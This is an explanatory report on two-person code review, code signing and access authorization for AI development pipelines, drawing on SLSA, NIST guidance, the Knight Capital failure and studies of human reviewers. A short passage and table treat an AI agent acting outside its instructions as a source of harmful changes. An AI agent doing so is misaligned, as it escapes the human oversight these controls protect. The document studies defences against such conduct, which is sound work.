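# Two-person review and code signing for changes to safety-critical AI systems

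## What these checks are and what they protect

Two-person review is a rule that a change takes effect only after someone other than its author has examined and approved it. Code signing means attaching a digital signature to code, so that others can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Organisations that run critical software often combine the two, so that people decide which changes may go ahead and machines run only software that has the right signature. Both controls come from ordinary software engineering, and AI developers have begun to apply them to their own systems. In an AI system, a "change" can be any edit that alters what the system does, including edits to code, settings, written instructions, training data or the trained numbers inside a model.

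### From an edit to a running system

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer wants to change one line in the program that scores a model's answers during training. She edits the line on her own machine, where it affects nobody else, and saves the edit as a commit, a snapshot of the files with her name and a short note. A version control system stores the commits and keeps every earlier state of the code. To get her commit into the version the whole team uses, she opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines she added and removed and stays pending until a colleague reviews it.

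In the review, the colleague reads those lines, asks about anything unclear, and approves or refuses the change. *Deploying Code*, a book chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues at Google, gives two conditions for review to be effective. Review has to be mandatory, because an adversary who can opt out will do so, and the reviewer has to understand the change and its implications, or the process decays into rubber-stamping. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification that grades the protection of source code and builds, adds that an approval should lapse if the author edits the pull request afterward. Once the change has a valid approval, the engineer can merge it, which adds it to the shared version.

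An automated process called a build turns merged source code into an artifact, the file that computers execute. Spradlin and colleagues warn that engineers who run builds by hand on their own workstations can use the wrong version or include edits that no colleague has seen, and that an intruder on the workstation can replace the finished file. They recommend a locked-down build system that fetches the code directly from the shared repository.

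In AI development, a training run plays a similar role to a software build. It takes in code and data and produces model weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) calls producing and deploying a model "almost identical" to building and deploying software. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more cautious. It says that the usual methods for tracking versions and reproducing results suit source code, but that the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and developers cannot fully track everything that went into them. The more cautious view seems right for review, because a colleague can approve every line that goes into a training run and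 still be unable to tell from those lines how the resulting model will behave.

The last two steps are signing and deployment, and signing depends on a hash. A hash function computes a short, fixed-length value from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one, according to one of the definitions in NIST's glossary entry *message digest*. Red Hat's *Digital Signatures* explains that nobody can work backwards from the value to the contents. Two different files can share a hash, but with a good function nobody can find such a pair in practice. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same enormous file of weights by comparing a few dozen characters.

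A hash alone does not show who produced the file, since anyone who swaps the file can publish a new hash beside it. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. Signing software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. The recipient's computer then hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. The check fails if the file has changed or if the signer used a different private key.

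A successful test establishes fairly little. NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* lists origin and integrity among a signature's guarantees but excludes confidentiality, so anyone who obtains a signed file can still read it. Microsoft's *Digital Signatures* adds that the signature came from the sender "or by someone who had access to the sender's private key", which is why organisations guard their keys so carefully.

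Deployment assigns the artifact to the place where it will run. For the engineer's scoring program, that is the cluster of computers that trains the model; for the finished model, it is the service that answers users. Spradlin and colleagues argue that this environment should check what is arriving as well as who sent it, because an authorised person can make a mistake or act in bad faith. One of Google's cloud services, for instance, can refuse by default any program that the organisation's build system has not signed. It has an emergency override, and the chapter advises monitoring the log for every use of it. The protection depends on conditions that somebody has to maintain, including that the build system accepts only permitted sources and that nothing else can reach the signing key.

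### Right, authorised, running

The controls along this path check three separate things: whether the change is correct, whether the right people authorised it, and whether it is what the machines are running.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same change. If the engineer meant to halve a penalty in the scoring program but deleted it instead, and her colleague missed the mistake, the organisation has authorised, signed and faithfully deployed a faulty change. A correct repair that someone copies straight onto a server is unauthorised. A good, approved change may also sit in the repository for weeks while the servers run an older build.

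Cryptography helps verify that a change was authorised and that the running code is the code that was approved. It cannot help verify that the code is correct, which people can only check by reading, testing and thinking. SLSA aims to ensure that source code reflects its producer's intent and that nobody tampers with it on the way to the user, but it does not assess whether the developers wrote good code. It also lists two threats to review that it does not currently address: a reviewer may approve a change without looking at it, or the author may deceive the reviewer. To link the running program to the approved source, SLSA relies on provenance, a verifiable record of which source and build process an artifact came from.

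### Approving a change and approving access

People use "two-person control" to mean either the review described above or two-party authorization, which requires a second person's consent when someone requests a sensitive action, such as access to model weights. In the version of two-party authorization that Anthropic describes, nobody has standing access to critical systems, and anyone who needs it must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. The company wants this pattern on all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models.

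NIST's catalogue of security controls uses the name "dual authorization" for two controls, one covering changes and the other covering actions. myctrl.tools' copy of the first, *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, requires two qualified people to approve and implement changes, both with the skill to judge whether the work is correct. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires only that two authorised people approve privileged commands and other actions. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of delay where public safety calls for an immediate response. Under NIST's more general definition, *dual authorization*, each of the two people should be able to detect an incorrect procedure. Spradlin and colleagues class code review as a form of multi-party authorization because no individual can submit a change alone.

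A reviewer sees the complete change before it takes effect, while a coworker who grants two hours of access sees only a name and a reason, and has to trust what the colleague does in that time. But review without access control is easy to get around, because an administrator who can log in to the build machine or change its settings directly doesn't need to open a pull request. Spradlin and colleagues advise finding and blocking every such path, and call this the hardest part of automating a release process.

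### The parts of an AI system that can change

Conventional software keeps program and data mostly separate. Booth and colleagues observe that AI systems blur that boundary, and they want secure storage for models, weights, training pipelines and reward models as well as ordinary code. What a reviewer can do with each of these varies greatly.

Training code and reward code (the part that scores a model's outputs and so steers what it learns) are ordinary text, so a competent engineer can read a change and tell what the program will now compute. It is much harder to predict what the model will learn as a result, and often the only way to find out is to run the training. Many developers also use a reward model, a second trained network that does the scoring. Engineers cannot read a change to the reward model's weights at all. Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from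 the models and data.

Training data is hard to review because there is too much of it for anyone to read in full, even though a single document or example conversation is easy to read. Even a reviewer who has read a hundred new examples would struggle to predict their combined effect. Booth and colleagues note that the data may also come from unknown and untrusted sources.

Changes to model weights are the hardest to review, because a comparison between two versions is a list of billions of altered numbers that means nothing to a human reader. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly. SLSA describes a smaller version of this problem, in which a reviewer of an altered image sees only raw binary differences, and recommends that the review system display the image. Weights have no comparable display, and the closest substitute is to run the new model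 on a set of tests, which examines only a sample of its behaviour. Hashes and signatures, however, work on weights as they do on any other file, and Booth and colleagues recommend both, along with multi-party authorization. They also suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to weights.

By contrast, a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a deployed model, is easy to read. It is usually short and in plain language, so a reviewer needs no special training. But one new sentence can shift the model's behaviour in every conversation at once, in ways that the wording does not reveal. Here too the reviewer needs test results alongside the text.

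Safety classifiers are separate models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers. Their weights are as opaque as any other model's. But the threshold at which a classifier blocks a message is a single number, so a reviewer can see when it changes and measure the effect on sample messages.

Monitoring consists of the code and settings that record activity and raise alerts. Access rules define who may do what. Both are readable, and a careful reviewer can usually judge a change to either. However, deleting an alert produces no error message, so a mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs the alert. Access rules also accumulate, and SLSA describes such configurations as almost impossible to get right and keep right, since mistakes creep in and people end up with permissions they should not have.

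Prompts, thresholds, alerts and access rules are configuration, which organisations tend to guard less well than code. Spradlin and colleagues note that engineers who would never release a program from a private copy of the source may deploy an unreviewed settings change without hesitation. They want configuration and code treated the same way, though they concede that not every setting fits a code-like process. The profile by Booth and colleagues does not cover configuration changes to AI products in service, because it excludes deployment and operation.

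### Where bad changes come from

Honest mistakes are presumably the most common source of problems. An engineer might introduce a flaw without noticing, or turn on a debugging feature in production that was meant only for testing. Review and automated tests together catch many of these mistakes.

A malicious insider already has legitimate access. SLSA cites SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency platform, where a contractor with repository access submitted a change that redirected funds to the contractor; a second reader could have caught it. Most controls cannot distinguish an insider from an outsider using a stolen account, so Spradlin and colleagues treat the two alike. An outsider may also bypass the repository. At Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, an attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file directly where customers downloaded the product, so reviewers had no chance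 to see it. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected source and build.

Attackers can also get past reviewers by compromising the build or a dependency, which is outside code that a project pulls in when it builds. Attackers who took over the build platform of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, inserted malicious behaviour during each build, so the software customers received contained more than the source code people had reviewed. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled a dependency published a malicious version of it without a matching update to its source code.

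The remaining source is an AI agent, a model that can write code and run commands, acting outside its instructions. SLSA's closest guidance concerns robot accounts, which are scripts with permission to submit changes. It calls for two people to review all changes, "even changes authored by robots". It also warns that a person who controls both a robot account and a personal one can fill both roles, and suggests barring robots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviewers. Similarly, when an engineer directs an agent and then approves its work, only one person has looked at it. The analogy is limited because SLSA addresses an adversary who takes over a robot, while an agent can depart from its instructions without an intruder.

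The entries below show roughly how the reasoning of Spradlin and colleagues and of SLSA applies to the five sources. Neither work discusses AI agents, so the entries for them extend that reasoning.

| Source of the bad change | Two-person review | Automated build, signing and a check at deployment | Two-party authorization of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Catches many, especially with tests | Prevents builds from the wrong or unreviewed code | Little effect |
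| Malicious insider | Raises the cost and the risk of discovery | Blocks programs that bypass the build system | Prevents solo access |
| Outsider with a stolen account | Stops a single account from changing code alone | Blocks files from outside the build system | Gives a coworker the chance to question the request |
| Compromised build or dependency | Little effect: the reviewer may never see the harmful part | Partial: a compromised build system can sign its own bad output | Limits who can alter the build system |
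| AI agent outside its instructions | Useful if the approver is independent of whoever directs the agent | Blocks deployment outside the normal path | Puts a human decision before a sensitive action |

Two people who conspire can defeat the first and last of these controls, and so can an outsider with two accounts. An organisation can require more reviewers or more senior ones, but according to SLSA, the added friction will probably bring diminishing returns. The NIST entries suggest rotating the duty, which is less burdensome and means nobody can count on a particular colleague to approve a change.

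## Why organisations began to require a second person, 1975–2012

Two-person rules came into computer security from banking and the military. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed separation of privilege among eight principles for designing protection. Where feasible, they argued, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one. They credited R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this principle applied to computers. Once the mechanism is locked, different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what it protects. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. They also described a user who wants a file to change only if two people agree,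 which is close to what a code repository can enforce today.

The two-key principle requires two people to authorise an action, but it does not require either of them to understand what they are authorising. In code review, a second person's approval therefore satisfies the principle even if that person did not examine the change.

Militaries apply the two-man rule to handling nuclear weapons as well as firing them. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, explains that two or more people should always be present where a single insider could cause a catastrophe. He describes the two-man rule as routine for nuclear weapons and says Russia's weapons guards work under a three-man rule.

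In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that computer security had concentrated on the military problem of keeping secrets, while companies cared more about whether their records were right. To control fraud and error, they proposed borrowing separation of duty from accounting. One employee orders goods, another records their arrival and a third approves the payment, so nobody can pay for undelivered goods without a colleague's help. Clark and Wilson applied the idea to software too, proposing that the person who certifies a program that alters the accounts should not also run it. They accepted that collusion defeats the scheme, and suggested choosing the participants at random to make collusion harder. In response, professional societies and government bodies sponsored a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of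 the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, gave American listed companies a legal reason to adopt such controls. Section 404 requires managers to assess their internal controls over financial reporting. The Act does not mention code review, but companies produce their financial statements with software, and a programmer who can change that software without anyone else's approval can alter the accounts. Auditors therefore began to ask who could change these programs and who had approved each change, and many companies stopped developers from deploying their own changes. Because the purpose was reliable financial statements, software that was not used for financial reporting could fall outside these controls.

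### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a brokerage in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In August 2012 an incomplete software update nearly bankrupted the firm, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

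The fault lay in SMARS, the system that split each customer order into smaller orders for the exchanges. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg was also broken by then. It had originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was full, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg.

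From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician reviewed the deployment, no written procedure required one to, and nobody realised that the eighth server still held the old Power Peg function. On 1 August, seven servers processed the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market however many shares Knight had already traded.

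In about 45 minutes, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

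The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have revealed the missed server and averted the events. It also found fault with much else:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it.
- No automatic control stopped trading when the firm's total exposure passed a limit. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit that nothing enforced.
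- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.
- Knight's own reviews never considered whether SMARS might malfunction, and its description of its controls was incomplete.
- The chief executive's annual certification stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem without checking whether its controls were adequate overall. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, the regulation on brokers' risk controls.

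Knight lacked a check of what was installed on its servers. A code reviewer might have questioned the reuse of an old flag, but the new code worked on seven servers, and reading it could not have revealed that the eighth had never received it. A script that compared hashes of the files on all eight would have found the omission more reliably than a second technician, and a working limit on total exposure would have reduced the loss whatever its cause. The SEC's claim about the double-check is plausible because this error was obvious to anyone who looked in the right place, which is not true of many flaws in code.

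### The arithmetic of a second reader

A second person adds less if the two people tend to miss the same things. Suppose each reviewer misses a flaw with probability 0.4 (an illustrative figure; the experiments on code reviewers measured actual rates). If their misses are independent, the probability that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Now suppose that the misses are correlated. Write p for the probability that each reviewer misses the flaw and ρ for the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that one reviewer's miss tells you nothing about the other's and 1 means that they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss is then

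p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both reviewers miss a flaw is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. The second reviewer therefore catches 30% of the flaws the first missed, compared with 60% if the reviewers were independent and none if the correlation were 1.

Correlation of this size can arise even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Suppose half of all flaws are easy to find, and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard, and each reviewer misses 75% of them. Each reviewer then misses 40% of all flaws. Even if they work separately, about 28% of flaws get past both of them, because the same flaws are hard for both. Separating the reviewers stops one from influencing the other, but they can still miss the same flaws. To reduce that overlap, an organisation needs reviewers with different knowledge, or a different kind of check, such as a test.

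The assumption of independence is even weaker in ordinary two-person review, because one of the two people wrote the change. The reviewer usually starts from the author's description of what the change does, and may adopt any misunderstanding it contains.

Collusion is a separate problem, and it depends mostly on who chooses the reviewer. If two engineers in a pool of 200 conspire and one of them writes a harmful change, a computer that assigns the reviewer at random from the other 199 will pick the accomplice about 0.5% of the time. If authors choose their own reviewers, the conspirator can pick the accomplice every time.

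Random assignment of reviewers protects less against collusion if only a few people understand the code. If only ten engineers can judge changes to a training program, and the author and an accomplice are both among them, random assignment picks the accomplice 1 time in 9. A larger pool would make collusion harder but would include reviewers who cannot follow the change. The organisation also has to stop authors from withdrawing a change and resubmitting it until they get the reviewer they want.

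### When extra guards make things worse

These calculations treat p as fixed, as though a reviewer reads just as carefully when someone else is also reading. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, challenged that assumption for guards at nuclear facilities. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that adding them could reduce security, for three reasons. Each new guard is another chance of hiring someone who will help the attackers, an example of what engineers call a common-mode error, where one fault disables several safeguards together. Guards may also work less hard because they expect their colleagues to cover for them, which he called social shirking. And managers who feel safer may take bigger risks, which he called overcompensation.

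Bunn, replying in the same journal, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare parts that don't affect one another. But he objected that Sagan's result depends on how strong the effects are, and nobody had published data on that. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. The force then became considerably more effective than it ever was in Sagan's version, and its effectiveness never collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, it rose to nearly 100%. He found multiplication more plausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that individual effectiveness falls to zero after a handful are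 hired.

If a force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, and the guards succeed or fail independently, Sagan's numbers give a 75% chance of success with one guard, 84% with two, 83% with three and 76% with four. Even under his pessimistic assumption about shirking, adding a second guard helps, and that is the only step that matters for a two-person rule. Adding a third or fourth lowers the chance of success, which is some reason to doubt that adding more approvers to a change is always safer.

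The same method shows how careless two reviewers can become before they catch fewer flaws than one working alone. If a lone reviewer misses 40% of flaws, adding a colleague makes matters worse only if each then misses more than about 63%, since 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.4. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 52%. Reviewers would have to become much less careful to reach either figure, but an engineer who approves without reading misses every flaw and so exceeds both.

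*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a security system with growing numbers of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how much real people relax their effort. Hospitals provide better evidence of that.

### What hospitals found when they measured double-checking

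Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases for evidence that this works. They found 13 usable studies and rated only three of them as good. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. They concluded that there is insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

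Several individual studies did find fewer errors when a second nurse checked. In a 1992 trial on three wards of an Australian geriatric unit, nurses gave 129,234 doses and made 2.12 recorded errors per 1,000 with double-checking, against 2.98 with single checks. That is a reduction of nearly a third, but less than one error per 1,000 doses, and the trial relied partly on staff to report their own mistakes. A Finnish study in which observers watched 1,058 administrations found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses checked. In a trial with insulin injections, however, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurses giving many of the doses.

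The most direct test was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted errors. Nurses caught the wrong dose 9% of the time with a single check and 33% with a double check. They caught the wrong drug 54% of the time with a single check and 100% with a double check. These gains are larger than we would expect if the two nurses caught errors independently. For example, two independent nurses who each catch 9% of dose errors should together catch about 17%. With so few pairs, this could be chance. The researchers also used different drugs for the two groups, and Koyama and colleagues point out that nurses may take more care with insulin, the drug in the double-check group, whether or not a double check is required.

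The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed that good studies were lacking, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that weak evidence was no reason to abandon independent checks, provided that hospitals used them judiciously. This seems a fair reading of the review, which found little evidence either way, though the argument relies heavily on the checks being independent.

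Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021) soon examined that point in a larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. They directly observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. Nearly all the nurses double-checked when the rules required it, but rarely independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse told the second what to expect, and the second confirmed it. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with single checks. Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

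When nurses chose to double-check a drug that did not require it, errors were less frequent and less serious. People may check more carefully when they have decided for themselves that a check is needed, or the nurses who volunteer for extra checks may be more careful to begin with. An observational study cannot easily separate these explanations. Either way, an organisation that counts completed checks would have rated the mandatory ones a success.

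Even a check of the right step can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that the team had already made when the double-check took place. All 29 still reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong and passed it. A resuscitation allows very little time, so the result may not carry over to calmer work. But haste and interruption are common on ordinary wards too. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, high workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main barriers to following the rule.

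Primed checking also has a counterpart in software, where the reviewer reads the author's summary and then looks for code that matches it. But checking a dose against a chart takes minutes and has a known right answer, while a code review may take much longer and have no known right answer. The hospital studies are good reason to distrust the figure of 0.16, but they can't provide a replacement for it.

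### Deterring and slowing an insider

The nurses in these studies were not trying to get a wrong dose past a colleague. Defenders of two-person rules can therefore accept the results and still want the rule, because it was meant to prevent deliberate harm as well as catch honest mistakes. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Sagan therefore had doubts about adding guards but was also concerned about the insiders whom two-person rules are meant to restrain. Bunn replied to him that a larger force increases the chance of hiring a traitor but also provides enough people to make sure that nobody handles a critical task alone.

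An insider has to consider the reviewer before acting. Suppose a reviewer has only a 30% chance of noticing a harmful change. An insider who needs five such changes will get all of them through about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), and each failure could lead to dismissal or prosecution. The alternatives are to recruit an accomplice, who might report the approach, or to take over a second account, which leaves more traces. All of this takes time, and the delay is itself useful. Bunn describes good security as detecting, delaying and defeating attackers, since a response is useless once they have finished. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related idea, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access. It discourages abuse by giving people an opportunity to judge whether the access is needed.

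The 30% figure may overstate how much a reviewer would catch, because a deliberately concealed flaw should be harder to find than an accidental one. Deterrence is also much harder to measure than medication errors, because an insider who decides against planting a flaw leaves no record. Deterrence works less well on an outsider with a stolen account, who has no job to lose. An insider works alongside the reviewers and knows how closely they read. If they routinely approve changes within a minute, the insider will have noticed, and the main deterrent left is that the change carries the insider's name.

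## What studies found about human code reviewers, 1976–2022

Whether a second reader catches or deters anything depends on how carefully people read code, which researchers have been trying to measure since the 1970s. The first influential figures came from IBM, where Michael Fagan had introduced formal inspections of programs. Fagan had started his career in hardware, where, he later recalled, engineers tried hard to find defects before production because once an error reached silicon, the manufacturer could only scrap the pieces, fix the design and run the lot again. He applied the same reasoning to software. In *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976), he estimated that fixing an error late in a project cost 10 to 100 times as much as fixing it early.

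### Formal inspections at IBM

A code inspection took place after the program first compiled cleanly and before anyone tested it. Fagan recommended a team of about four: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a moderator who ran the process. The moderator had to be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project, and received brief training. All four first studied the material alone. They then met, and one of them, the reader, paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others asked questions until they recognised an error. The moderator recorded its type and severity and the reader carried on, because the meeting was only for finding errors, which were fixed afterwards. The moderator then checked every fix, and if the author had reworked more than 5% of the material, the team inspected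 all of it again.

In Fagan's experience, people did not find errors well until someone taught them how to look. Inspectors therefore studied the kinds of error most common in recent inspections, along with checklists of clues for spotting each kind. Many checklist items concerned possible omissions, such as a value the program never tests. Fagan also warned managers not to use inspection results to judge a programmer's performance.

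The process was slow. For systems programming, such as work on an operating system, Fagan suggested planning on 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend a total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines, not counting the time to fix errors. Inspecting business software was faster, with a team at the insurer Aetna covering about 539 statements of code an hour. Fagan advised against sessions longer than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that until they had done something else for a while.

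Aetna's results are the most favourable to inspections. Two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements, and inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another 8, and nobody found any more during acceptance testing or the first six months of use, so inspections had caught 82% of the known errors. In one systems programming case, they caught about two thirds.

Both percentages combine an inspection of the design with a later inspection of the code, so reading the code alone caught less. The totals also include only errors that somebody eventually noticed, which makes the detection rates look higher than they were. Each percentage comes from a single project, and IBM published the paper about its own method, with a caution that the results could not represent every situation. In a somewhat more informative comparison from the same paper, inspected code had 38% fewer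 errors per thousand lines in later testing than code whose authors had led colleagues through it in a less formal "walk-through".

Fagan, who invented the inspection method, also measured whether each inspection saved more time than it took. For every thousand lines of code, the design inspection saved a net 94 programmer hours and the code inspection saved 51. A third inspection, held after programmers had unit-tested their code, took 20 hours more than it saved.

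### From meetings to pull requests

Reviewing all code this way was impractical for most organisations. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), attribute the method's limited adoption to its slow, cumbersome meetings, and cite an earlier finding that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took. Meetings were also difficult for open-source projects, whose contributors lived all over the world and rarely met.

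*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the practices that replaced inspections. Until the late 2000s, most large open-source projects circulated proposed changes by email, and members replied when they had time. Companies and projects then built tools that put the changed lines, the discussion and the approval on one screen. The pull request is one example. Reviewers work alone, when it suits them, and read only what the author has changed.

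Pull-request review took little enough effort that an organisation could require it for every change before merging, and it left a written record of who had approved what. But it dropped most of the structure that Fagan thought essential. A pull request has no trained moderator, nobody has to prepare, and nobody has to go through every branch of the program. Reviewers may see little beyond the edited lines, whereas inspectors also had the design documents. Most organisations also stopped counting how many errors reviewers found and how many turned up later, so they no longer knew how well review was working. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites strong evidence that the lighter process has less predictable results and that findings about inspections do not simply carry over to it. Fagan's 82% is therefore a poor guide to the share of errors that pull-request review will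 catch.

Lighter review was not always compulsory either. Sadowski and colleagues note that CodeFlow, Microsoft's review tool, let authors submit changes without approval. In contrast, Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, merged changes only after reviewers had approved them and they had passed automated tests.

### What reviewers do at Microsoft and Google

Bacchelli and Bird studied how Microsoft's programmers used CodeFlow. They watched and interviewed 17 people from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. In the survey, 44% of managers and 44% of programmers said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code. But only 78 of the comments (14%) concerned defects. The largest group (29%) suggested improvements, such as making the code more readable or removing unused code. In the second-largest group, reviewers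 were trying to understand the change or authors were explaining it.

Most of the comments about defects pointed out small slips in logic, such as a wrong condition. Only five concerned security.

The 14% is a share of comments, not the share of defects that reviewers caught. If most changes contained no serious defects, reviewers would have had little to discuss except style. Bacchelli and Bird thought this explanation insufficient because their interviewees complained that colleagues looked for easy errors. One senior developer had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss a security problem. That is believable, but nobody knew how many defects the changes contained, so the study could not measure how often it happened.

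Bacchelli and Bird traced the problem mainly to how well reviewers understood the code. Programmers told them that finding defects required a better grasp of the change than any other purpose of review. In the survey, 91% said they took longer to review unfamiliar files, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. Someone reviewing a small change in unfamiliar code often had to either read far more than the change itself or comment only on what they could judge without doing so.

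Managers also said they required review to make sure that nobody changed the code secretly. A reviewer can serve that purpose without finding any defects, which may partly explain why companies are content with a practice that finds fewer defects than their staff expect.

Google required review almost from the beginning. The early employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a welcome extra. The researchers analysed about 9 million changes that Google's developers made between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change altered 24 lines, and more than a tenth altered only one. The median was 44 lines at the chip maker AMD and 263 at the telephone equipment maker Lucent. Fewer than a quarter of Google's changes had more than one reviewer, although earlier research on other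 projects had concluded that two was the best number. The median review took less than four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 24 hours in the AMD, Microsoft and Chrome OS projects that other researchers had measured.

Google's reviewers read much smaller pieces of code than IBM's inspectors, usually with only one reviewer per change, but there is no sign that they read faster. The median developer at Google reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week doing so, or very roughly 40 minutes a change. Fagan's rates would allow each inspector about 20 minutes to prepare and discuss 24 lines. The comparison is crude, since a few large changes probably took up much of the time at Google.

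Google's logs don't record what those reviewers missed. Most changes received no comment beyond the approval, which could mean that the code was good or that nobody looked closely. Sadowski and colleagues also surveyed 44 engineers about a change each had recently submitted. All 44 considered code review at Google valuable, but only two reported that a comment on that change had found a bug. Three said review had less impact on their changes because they were small configuration changes. Yet a single yes-or-no setting can cause a disaster, as happened at Knight Capital in 2012.

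### Experiments with known flaws

To measure what reviewers miss, researchers need code whose flaws they already know. Edmundson and colleagues (2013) hired developers to review a web application with known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, describe the developers as relatively ineffective. Edmundson and colleagues concluded that manual review could be impractical because it might take several reviewers to find one vulnerability. These developers knew they were looking for security problems, which ordinary reviewers are usually not told to do.

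Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, and asked them to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. They did not tell participants the purpose of the experiment. The program accepted user input without checking that it was safe. Some participants reviewed a version open to SQL injection, a well-known weakness in which text from a user becomes part of a database command. Textbooks describe this attack, and the vulnerable command was visible in the code. The others reviewed a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number. To find that flaw, reviewers had to imagine how someone might abuse the program.

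Participants found the textbook flaw much more readily. After the first review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. A significant number then found it, so they had known enough to recognise it but had not been looking for it. Sixty participants (41%) still could not find it, so lack of attention cannot fully explain why they missed it.

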